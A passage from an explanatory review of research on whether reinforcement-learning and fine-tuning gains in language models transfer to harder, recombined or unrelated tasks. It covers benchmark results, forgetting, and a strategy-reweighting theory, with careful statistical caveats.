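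The exploratory tests use the same family of problems but make them harder. In the gravity family, Basic problems have boxes with three or four sides, very weak gravity and balls moving at 200 to 400 metres per second. Hard problems have smaller boxes with seven or eight sides, tilted gravity and balls moving at 800 to 1,000 metres per second. The compositional tests combine families, and the transformative tests use balls that repeat exactly the same path.

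| Test | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|
| Basic, new instances | 70–85% |
| Easy | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | Under 10% |
| Combined skills | 60–70% |
| Repeating paths | Near zero |

Before training, the model rarely solved problems above Basic and solved almost none of the combined ones. Training therefore taught it something that carried over, but the benefit shrank quickly as problems got harder. A user whose problems all resemble the Hard ones would have gained almost nothing from this run, even though it looked excellent on its held-out test.

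The model did better on combined skills than on Medium problems that need only one skill, so the five tests are not strictly ordered by difficulty. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easy to recombine because the model can merge the code for one effect with the code for another. On their earlier mathematics benchmark, OMEGA, models had recombined skills poorly. DELTA's appendix gives a different example of a combined test, a rotating ball in a rotating box, and sets it at the Basic level. A model may therefore combine skills well at the difficulty it trained on and still fail when either skill gets harder.

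The failure on repeating paths is harder to interpret. These paths obey the same physics as any other, so an accurate simulation would get them right without any new method. The failure suggests the model's programs were less general than their Basic scores implied. But according to the appendix, these tests also used a different prompt format and checked positions over whole cycles. Those changes could have caused some of the failures, so the near-zero score is weak evidence that the model cannot find new methods.

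### Six coding benchmarks after one training run

Mehta and colleagues tested how far training carries over in more realistic software work. They used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. In 1,000 of these, the model changes an existing code project in response to a request. In the other 700, it works at a command line to produce a result such as a file or a working service. The model went through the set once, making eight attempts at each task.

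An attempt's reward was the share of requested checks it passed, or zero if it broke anything in the project that had worked before. An attempt that passed all 12 requested checks still got zero reward if it failed one of 100 tests of existing behaviour. The command-line tasks had no tests of existing behaviour, so their reward was just the share of checks passed.

The researchers then compared the base and trained models on six outside benchmarks. They found no overlap between these benchmarks and the training tasks, and four of the six came out after they had collected the training data.

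| Benchmark | Tasks | Difference from training | Before | After | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | Same format | 60.1% | 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | Larger features | 31.0% | 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | Same format, new harness | 67.4% | 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | Harder tasks, open internet | 1.4% | 12.1% | 2.5 to 20.8 |
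| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | Revised version of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | Work lasting hours, new harness | 5.0% | 25.0% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

All six scores rose, by 4.7 to 20.0 points. Three of the intervals include zero, so the case for a real improvement depends on the combined results. The team counted the two related Terminal-Bench versions once and estimated a combined gain of 7.0 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 11.0. This estimate is a better guide to the size of the effect than the 20-point gain on SWE-Marathon, which amounts to four more tasks.

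To find out what had changed, Mehta and colleagues read the two models' work on the same tasks and described four mistakes that the base model made and the trained model avoided:

- **Lost requirements.** In a task with 20 requirements, the base model built almost everything but put two functions in the wrong place. It passed 121 of 137 tests, and the trained model passed them all.
- **Narrow testing.** A feature had to work for both named and unnamed functions. The base model wrote code for unnamed ones and then tested only those.
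- **Silent regressions.** Asked to stop web pages from shifting as they loaded, the base model deleted two components that it should have kept.
- **Weak ground truth.** The base model treated a two-dimensional physics problem as one-dimensional, then checked its answer against data built on the same assumption. The trained model made up a two-dimensional problem with a known solution and used that as its check.

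These habits would help with almost any programming task, which fits the gains on unfamiliar benchmarks. But the evidence for them is selective. The team focused on tasks that the base model had failed and the trained model had passed, where the trained model must have avoided the mistake that made the base model fail. They don't report how often each mistake occurred across all runs, so readers can't tell how much rarer each one became. The trained model also needed fewer steps, which is a more general sign of changed behaviour. Across all tasks, solved or not, the median fell from 150 to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3.

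The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training data of this kind and so benefits from a good result. They took precautions, such as deciding in advance to report the final version of the model and tuning no settings on the benchmarks. But they ran each benchmark only once, and a single run can be misleading. On DeepSWE, the base model's public score was 31.0%, but the team got 26.5% when they ran the same model with the same harness. They measured their gain against the public score, which made it smaller. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 they had only a public score to compare with, so differences in set-up could account for part of the 14.6-point gain. The combined improvement is still statistically significant without those two benchmarks (p = 0.02).

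The results under the two unfamiliar harnesses are encouraging, but the team ran each benchmark under only one harness, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the harness. The team also did not train a second copy of the model on cheaper tasks, so the experiment does not show that expert-written tasks are worth their price.

### Agents in unfamiliar environments

Gains carried over much less in an experiment that changed the surroundings more. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters to act step by step in five environments. The environments were an online shop (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting items from the game Minecraft (TextCraft), household chores (ALFWorld) and a simple grid world (BabyAI).

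Within one environment, training on easy tasks helped with hard ones. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 17.4% to 77.5% on hard shopping tasks after practising only on easy ones, although on hard SearchQA questions it went only from 10.4% to 21.1%. The team then trained a separate copy in each environment and tested it in the other four:

| 7-billion-parameter model trained on | Gain in that environment | Average change in the other four | Range in the other four |
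|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +58 points | +5 | −2 to +12 |
| SearchQA | +15 | +6 | −10 to +18 |
| TextCraft | +47 | +7 | +1 to +11 |
| ALFWorld | +65 | +3 | −2 to +6 |
| BabyAI | +22 | −3 | −18 to +6 |

The larger model's scores rose by an average of 41 points in the trained environment and 3.44 points in unfamiliar ones. The smaller model's rose by an average of 51 and 3.32 points. Across both models, 28 of the 40 scores in unfamiliar environments rose and 12 fell.

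Practice with a search engine raised the larger model's WebShop score by 18 points, which makes sense because shopping also requires good search queries. The worst loss also came on WebShop, where the larger model's score fell from 28.59% to 10.25% after training on BabyAI. Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.30% to 28.36%.

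These results are compatible with Mehta's. The coding benchmarks changed the tasks and sometimes the harness, but they all involved programming. Moving from a grid world to a shop changes the actions, the feedback and the knowledge required. Mehta's model was also more than a hundred times larger, and its training tasks were more varied than those of any single environment in the other study. Any of these differences could explain why more of the benefit carried over in Mehta's study.

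### Changed rules

A more precise test changes one rule and keeps the rest of the task the same. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) did this with a card game and a navigation task in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, which compared reinforcement learning (RL) with supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

In the card game, the model must use arithmetic to combine the values of four cards into 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13. With a queen, two fours and a six, the model could use 10 + 4 + 4 + 6 = 24 under the training rule. Under the new rule, the same sum gives 26, so the model needs another solution, such as 12 × 4 − 4 × 6. In the navigation task, the model trained with compass directions such as "north" and had to switch to directions such as "left" and "slightly right". The prompt stated the new rule each time. The team also tested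 changes in appearance, with red cards instead of black and routes in other cities instead of New York.

| Changed version | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, new card values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Navigation, new directions (correct steps) | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Card game with images, red cards | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation with images, other cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

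Supervised fine-tuning made the model worse on every changed version, and almost destroyed its ability to navigate with the new directions. Reinforcement learning helped every time, but the card-playing model still succeeded only 15% of the time, so "generalises" overstates the result. The comparison also doesn't fully separate the two methods, because every model started with some supervised fine-tuning. Without it, the base model's answers were too disorganised to earn rewards. Reinforcement learning could not restore performance under the new rules in a model that had already had too much supervised fine-tuning.

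Later work traced much of the failure to the training data. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) used the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Their model learned Sokoban with the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the prompt told it to write 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead, its success rate fell from 98% to zero. When the researchers kept the new instructions but scored the answers by the old rule, the model succeeded 93% of the time. It could still solve the puzzles, but it ignored the part of the prompt that had never varied in training.

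When each training example used four random words for the moves, success with unfamiliar names rose to between 84% and 92%, but success on harder puzzles with two boxes stayed at about a third. Adding worked reasoning to the examples raised success on the two-box puzzles to 58%, compared with 36% for reinforcement learning, and success with unfamiliar names to at least 97%.

Lin and colleagues show that supervised fine-tuning need not lead to memorisation, but their result is weaker evidence against reinforcement learning than it looks. The worked reasoning came from another model that had learned the tasks by reinforcement learning. They also picked the best version of each model by its average score on the tests, which inflates the results for all the methods. On five-card hands, one of their two models still did better with reinforcement learning (37% against 23%). Ignoring the prompt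 doesn't explain every failure either, because their other model did badly in the card game under both the old and the new scoring.

Two further studies, on whether training in mathematics helps with other subjects, also found that the gap between training methods depended on how researchers set up the comparison. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found that supervised fine-tuning caught up with reinforcement learning when it used as many attempts, about 138,000, instead of one correct solution per problem. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that scores outside mathematics often fell at first and recovered with longer training, so a short run can make supervised fine-tuning look worse than it is. The training method is therefore a poor predictor of whether a gain will survive a change of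 rules, and the variety of the training examples is a better one.

### Building a held-out suite

A developer who wants to know how much of a gain depends on conventions should first list everything that stays the same across the training problems, such as the wording of the instructions, the action names, the answer format, the harness and the time limit. The next step is to take one set of new problems and make several versions of it, each with a single convention changed. Both the base model and the trained model then attempt every version. The results might look like this:

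| Version of the same problems | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conventions | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| Reworded instructions | 40% | 68% | 28 |
| New harness | 30% | 57% | 27 |
| New answer format | 38% | 50% | 12 |

In this invented example, the trained model scores 13 points lower with the new harness but keeps almost all of its gain over the base model, because the harness makes the problems harder for the base model too. The gain depends much more on the answer format, since changing it removes 18 of the 30 points. Rescoring those answers under the old format, as Lin and colleagues did with their renamed moves, would show whether the model still solves the problems but writes its answers the old way.

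A second check is to train another copy of the base model on the conventions alone, using problems it can already solve, written in the same format. If this copy gains 12 points on the original test, 12 of the 30 points probably required no new problem-solving ability. Such gains can be large. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which just ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning scores.

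Tests that use harder problems, recombined skills or problems that need a new method should keep the original conventions, so that a failure has only one likely cause. DELTA's test with repeating paths also changed the prompt format, so its result is hard to interpret. Someone should also solve each new problem, or have a trusted program do it, to confirm that it has a solution. If the problem is supposed to need a new method, they should also check that the familiar one fails.

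Each new version of the task needs many problems. If a model's true success rate rises from 50% to 60%, the developer must test the old and new models on separate sets of nearly 400 problems each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. Giving both models the same problems usually reduces that number, but 20 would still be too few. The developer should write the problems after fixing the training data, keep them private, and use other problems to choose between versions of the model.

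## Testing for gains and losses in other domains

Training on one task can also improve or worsen a model's performance on unrelated tasks. Cheng and colleagues measured these changes in Qwen3-14B-Base, the 14-billion-parameter model from their forecasting experiments, after reinforcement learning on 48,000 mathematics problems. They also trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions, on the same problems. They tested both on 18 benchmarks, 14 of them outside mathematics.

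| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen, before and after | Gemma, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 14.3% → 33.1% | 25.9% → 28.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.4% → 35.3% | 30.5% → 30.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.4% → 47.3% | 38.1% → 35.9% |
| ACPBench | Planning | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 50.0% → 63.5% | 76.5% → 68.1% |
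| ToolUse | Calling software tools correctly | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 66.2% → 59.6% | 69.3% → 68.1% |
| HaluEval | Spotting false answers | 35.8% → 29.1% | 61.2% → 60.2% |
| WildJailbreak | Refusing when it should | 29.4% → 21.0% | 27.3% → 25.6% |

Qwen improved on all four mathematics benchmarks. Gemma improved on three and lost 0.2 points on the other. Outside mathematics, Qwen's score rose on eight of the 14 benchmarks and Gemma's rose on four. Their scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14. Both models got worse at following instructions and spotting false answers, and both did worse on two tests of refusal.

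Some of these changes are tiny, and Cheng and colleagues give no margins of error. If training had only shifted scores at random, at least ten of 14 independent scores would fall about 9% of the time, so the drop in ten of Gemma's scores is not strong evidence of general harm. Its 8-point loss on MC-TACO is harder to explain by chance.

A change in score may also have little to do with ability. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, Qwen rose from 11.8% to 53.6% and Gemma from 52.3% to 78.6%. CoQA is scored by how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, so a model can gain a lot by answering briefly and stopping. Qwen's loss on ToolUse may be partly due to not stopping after the answer. When asked for five facts about axolotls, the base model wrote one correct tool call. The trained model wrote the same call but then made up the rest of the conversation and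 repeated the call, so it failed.

The copy of Qwen that had programming problems added to its training set scored 30.2% on the programming benchmark CodeContests instead of 23.6%, and 46.2% on AIME 2024 instead of 33.1%. But it scored even lower on ToolUse (20.6%) and IFEval (56.7%), so the extra variety did not prevent losses in those skills.

Scores in other domains are also harder to forecast than scores in mathematics. The S-shaped curve fitted to the mathematics-trained Qwen's LiveCodeBench scores has a ceiling of 100% and reaches the midpoint of its rise beyond a million GPU-hours. But the measurements covered only about 4,000 GPU-hours, so they give almost no information about where the curve will level off.

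### Success within 1,024 attempts

Cheng and colleagues also gave each model 1,024 attempts at every problem on six benchmarks. These are some of the results after training on mathematics alone:

| Benchmark | Model | Pass@1 | Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% |
| MATH-500 | Gemma | 81.3% → 82.7% | 94.8% → 94.4% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
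| AIME 2024 | Gemma | 24.4% → 27.8% | 80.0% → 76.7% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | Gemma | 18.1% → 20.5% | 66.7% → 60.0% |
| BoxNet | Qwen | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |
| BoxNet | Gemma | 9.1% → 7.3% | 16.0% → 30.0% |

In mathematics, pass@1 rose in all six comparisons and pass@1024 fell in five. The falls on AIME are weak evidence because each year's test has only 30 problems. Qwen's fall on AIME 2024 came from two problems. The base model had solved one of them three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once, so the trained model could easily have missed both by chance.

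BoxNet, a planning task in which the model moves coloured boxes to their targets, gives clearer evidence of a gain. Qwen solved 17 more of the 100 problems within 1,024 attempts, although it had trained only on mathematics. Gemma solved 14 more but became less reliable on problems it could already solve, so its pass@1 fell. On one problem, Gemma went from no successes to 749.

Losses on single problems can be just as large. One CodeContests problem asks for the sum of all pairwise differences in a long list of numbers. The base Qwen model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After training on mathematics and programming, the model never solved it, because every program it wrote was too slow. The model's average pass@1 on CodeContests still rose from 19.7% to 31.6%.

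These results fit the view, from the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities, that either outcome is possible.

### Training as a change of strategy

Cheng and colleagues explain both the gains and the losses with a simple model of reasoning. The language model first picks a strategy, such as an exhaustive search or an algebraic simplification, and then carries it out. Training makes the language model pick strategies that earn reward more often and others less often. These preferences carry over to new tasks that the language model treats as similar, whether or not the strategies suit those tasks.

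Suppose that a base model facing a new task uses strategies a, b and c with probability 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that training favours a and b equally. In the limit, c disappears and the other two keep their relative sizes. Dividing by their total of 0.8 gives 0.625 for a and 0.375 for b. In general, if only some strategies work on the new task,

**success rate after training = P(strategy is favoured and works) / P(strategy is favoured)**

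where both probabilities come from the base model. Success on a task that needs b rises from 0.30 to 0.375, while success on a task that needs c falls from 0.20 to 0.

The example assumes that the right strategy always succeeds. If the model carried out b correctly only 80% of the time, both before and after training, its success rate would go from 0.24 to 0.30. The theory also assumes:

- a fixed list of strategies, so training cannot invent one
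- training problems that the model represents independently of one another
- training that runs to completion, with almost no penalty for moving away from the base model
- no change in how well the model carries out each strategy on the new task

Here, the "favoured" strategies are only those with the most total support from the training problems. Each problem supports every strategy that solves it, with more weight if the problem resembles the new task. Strategies with less total support eventually disappear, so b would disappear even if a had only slightly more support.

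The shift is gradual when training stops earlier. Training changes each strategy's share on a training problem by some factor. The strategy's share on the new task is multiplied by that factor raised to the power of the similarity between the training problem and the new task. The shares are then rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose there is one training problem, with the same starting shares as the new task, and training has halved c's share there from 20% to 10%. With a similarity of 1, c's share on the new task also falls to 10%, but with a similarity of 0.5 it falls only to about 14%.

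Reweighting can also greatly raise pass@1024 without giving the model a new strategy. If the base model uses the only working strategy once in 2,000 attempts, it has about a 40% chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts. If training makes that strategy ten times as common, the chance rises to over 99%.

To look for such shifts, Cheng and colleagues compared 16 answers from the base Qwen model with 16 from the mathematics-trained one on each of 240 questions. They had another AI model sort the answers by strategy. The base model used an average of 3.24 strategies per question, and the trained model used 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used binary search in eight answers, nested loops in six and a third method in two, while the trained model used binary search every time.

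About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This does not disprove the theory, because a strategy that the base model uses 10% of the time would be missing from 16 answers about 19% of the time.

The theory is less useful for prediction, because nobody has a full list of a real model's strategies or a measure of how much each training problem supports them on a new task. A developer can use it to explain why mathematics training helped Qwen with planning and hurt Gemma, but could not have used it to predict those results.

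### Evidence for broader transfer

Huan and colleagues reported wider benefits in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They found that reinforcement learning on mathematics improved performance in other domains, and that supervised fine-tuning transferred less broadly. Cheng and colleagues took their mathematics problems from that work, so the choice of problems is unlikely to explain why they found more losses. Cheng's Qwen results partly agree with Huan's, but the Gemma results show that the same training can help another model much less.

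Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, also found broad gains. They trained two smaller Qwen models with reinforcement learning and tested them on five sets of general-knowledge and science questions. Nine of the ten scores rose, while the 7-billion-parameter model's score on CommonsenseQA fell from 77.6% to 76.1%.

The choice of tests probably explains part of the difference from Cheng's results. All five of Shi's general tests are multiple-choice, and none measures refusal, tool use or exact instruction-following, where Cheng's Qwen model got worse. Some of the gain may also come from learning to answer in the right format. The 4-billion-parameter base model scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, about what random guessing among five options would give, and rose to 50.5% after training.

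Shi and colleagues also trained an auxiliary network to describe the internal activity of the base and trained models with one shared set of features, each active only some of the time. Using questions that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right, they selected the features that were stronger in the trained model on every task. Disabling these features made the trained model significantly worse, and amplifying them improved the base model, even on tasks that were not used in the selection.

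These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the features changed the scores. But they were tested only on questions where training helped, so they can explain gains but not losses. A study of losses would start from questions that the base model got right and the trained model got wrong.

Games can also provide useful training. Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 games drawn as grids of text symbols. They trained two other copies with the same method, one on 100 mathematics problems and one on 100 programming problems. All the models then answered 3,100 questions from Reasoning Gym, a collection of algebra, geometry, logic and other puzzles:

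| Training | Reasoning Gym score |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 56.04% |
| Programming | 58.98% |
| Mathematics | 62.29% |
| Games | 63.48% |

The gain of 7.4 points over the base model is convincing for this test, and puzzles that are not games showed a similar gain at a shorter limit of 8,000 tokens per answer. The lead of 1.2 points over mathematics training is much less secure. Its 95% interval, 0.4 to 2.0 points, covers only the uncertainty of the test, and Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained each model only once. Mathematics training also did better than game training when answers were limited to 2,000 or 8,000 tokens. The games also had the advantage of continually producing new situations, while the mathematics problems stayed the same.

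Part of the improvement may come from the model finishing more of its answers. The main results used a limit of about 32,000 tokens, which cut off 22.6% of the base model's answers and only 6.5% of the game-trained model's. That 16-point difference is more than twice the gain in score. But training on mathematics and programming also reduced unfinished answers, so this does not explain why training on games did slightly better.

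Game training brought no clear benefit in more distant domains. Accuracy on recent mathematics competitions went from 78.6% to 78.4%. The model's score fell from 9.6% to 7.2% on SWE-bench Verified and rose from 8.0% to 8.9% on a large part of SWE-bench Pro, but neither change was statistically significant.

In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to prove mathematical results with the help of a textbook, which it could search and read one section at a time. An AI judge compared each proof with a reference solution hidden from the model. The model's accuracy rose from 51.5% to 79.5% after training on 4,557 problems from 132 textbooks.

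The model also improved on material it had not been trained on. Accuracy rose from 65.2% to 85.2% on new textbooks in familiar subjects, and from 56.8% to 86.7% on probability and statistics, which Kong and colleagues had kept out of training. Much of the gain came from better reasoning in general, since accuracy without a textbook rose from 55.7% to 71.7%. The trained model still scored 7.8 points higher with the textbook than without it, while the base model had scored lower with it.

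Gains on other kinds of work were much smaller. The model's score rose from 50.2% to 51.9% on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of searching through documents, and from 14.8% to 17.1% on CL-bench, a test of learning from supplied material. On the part of CL-bench that tests whether a model can carry out a prescribed procedure, its score fell from 16.6% to 15.9%. Four other versions, trained without a textbook or with passages chosen in advance, also got worse at procedures. Kong and colleagues suggest that training on proofs rewards valid arguments but not following a set of steps faithfully. The drops are small, but Qwen's drop on IFEval fits the same explanation.

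Rewarding only correct proofs also nearly eliminated the habit the training was meant to teach, which was consulting the book. When Kong and colleagues used this reward, accuracy rose steadily to 74.9%, but the share of attempts in which the model consulted the book fell from 36.9% to 6.7%. The accuracy score alone would not have revealed this decline. Adding a bonus for consulting the book and a penalty for wasteful lookups raised the share to 58.4% and accuracy to 79.5%.

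### Forgetting under the two training methods

Training a model on one task can make it worse at others, which is called forgetting. Forgetting is usually more severe after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of each model on 40,000 correct mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-32B, a larger Qwen model. The Gemma copy got worse on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, and the Qwen copy got worse on ten of them.

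Shi and colleagues found the same pattern when they used identical training data for both methods:

| Model and test | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, SciQ (science) | 78.5% | 51.8% | 89.5% |
| 4 billion parameters, ARC-Challenge (science) | 36.0% | 34.4% | 39.3% |
| 7 billion parameters, SciQ | 86.9% | 79.4% | 90.7% |
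| 7 billion parameters, CommonsenseQA | 77.6% | 30.1% | 76.1% |

Some apparent forgetting is a failure to give a usable answer. In Cheng's experiments, both fine-tuned models scored exactly zero on HaluEval, which only requires a yes or no. Even random answers would sometimes be right, so a score of zero is poor evidence of how much knowledge the models retained.

Researchers have proposed several reasons for the difference between the methods. In Cheng's theory, reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that solves the training problems, while supervised fine-tuning strengthens only those in the worked solutions. Suppose that, in the example with strategies a, b and c, every worked solution used a. Fine-tuning would then raise success on a task that needs a from 0.5 to 1, compared with 0.625 for reinforcement learning. But on a task that needs b, fine-tuning would lower success to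 0, while reinforcement learning would raise it to 0.375.

Another reason reinforcement learning causes less forgetting is that it trains a model on its own attempts, while worked solutions may be unlike anything the model would write. According to Cheng and colleagues, *Retaining by Doing* (2026) identifies this as a major reason. This difference would also help explain why Gemma lost more than Qwen, since another Qwen model had written the solutions. Huan and colleagues attributed the forgetting to larger changes in the model's internal representations and outputs. This is consistent with Shi's analysis of features, in which supervised fine-tuning quickly added many specialised features, while reinforcement learning changed the base model's features more slowly and left most of them in place.

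These explanations are compatible, but the experiments do not distinguish between them. Cheng and colleagues also used a learning rate 50 times higher for supervised fine-tuning, which allows much larger changes at each step and could have caused some of the forgetting.

Fine-tuned Qwen still improved on four of the 14 outside benchmarks, and on GPQA-Diamond it reached 56.1%, compared with 47.3% after reinforcement learning. It also gained far more in mathematics, scoring 63.0% on AIME 2024 against 33.1% with reinforcement learning. This larger gain may explain some of its forgetting, so a fairer comparison would stop both methods at the same mathematics score. A larger gain cannot explain the forgetting in Shi's experiments, where reinforcement learning also did better in mathematics. However, Gemma's lower scores on ten benchmarks suggest that reinforcement learning does not prevent forgetting.

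Developers therefore have to test for losses whichever method they use. They should choose the tests before seeing any results, and include skills that the training reward does not measure, such as refusing harmful requests and following a procedure exactly. Reporting unusable answers separately from wrong ones would show how much of any loss better formatting might recover.

### Work without an automatic score

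All the transfer results so far come from tests with a scoring rule. Much valuable work has no such rule, because people disagree about what counts as good or can judge only the finished product. Developers can sometimes turn such work into an explicit task by writing down what a good result must do.

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, did this for interactive web applications. They wrote a checklist of requirements for each application, such as a panel that opens when the user clicks a button, and had an AI model check the generated code against it. Code in the wrong format or with source errors earned 0, and code that would fail when run earned 0.1. Anything better earned

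**0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − P)**

where P is the total penalty for unmet requirements. With a penalty of 0.25, for example, the reward is 0.8. The model had already had supervised fine-tuning on this kind of work. The new training raised its pass rate on MiniAppBench, a test of such applications, from 26.85% to 41.25%, and its score on a second test, ArtifactsBench, from 71.71 to 76.19.

The method requires someone to list the requirements in advance. That is much harder for research, where part of the work is deciding what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and each paper's original authors graded the result. The agents completed all the engineering without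 human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions.

This design avoids two common problems. The agents could not have found the answers in published work, and the graders knew the questions better than an ordinary reviewer would. But the graders knew their own answers, which may have made them less open to a different approach.

These two cases show that agents can do all the engineering for a research project and still fail to answer its question, but they are far too few to estimate how often this happens. Even if the two papers were a random sample of research, two failures would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 78%. They were not a random sample, and other agents might have done better.

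The experiment also did not compare agents before and after training, so it cannot show whether training on scored tasks improves their research. To find out, researchers would have to give the same unpublished questions to a base model and its trained version, and have experts grade the results without knowing which model produced them.
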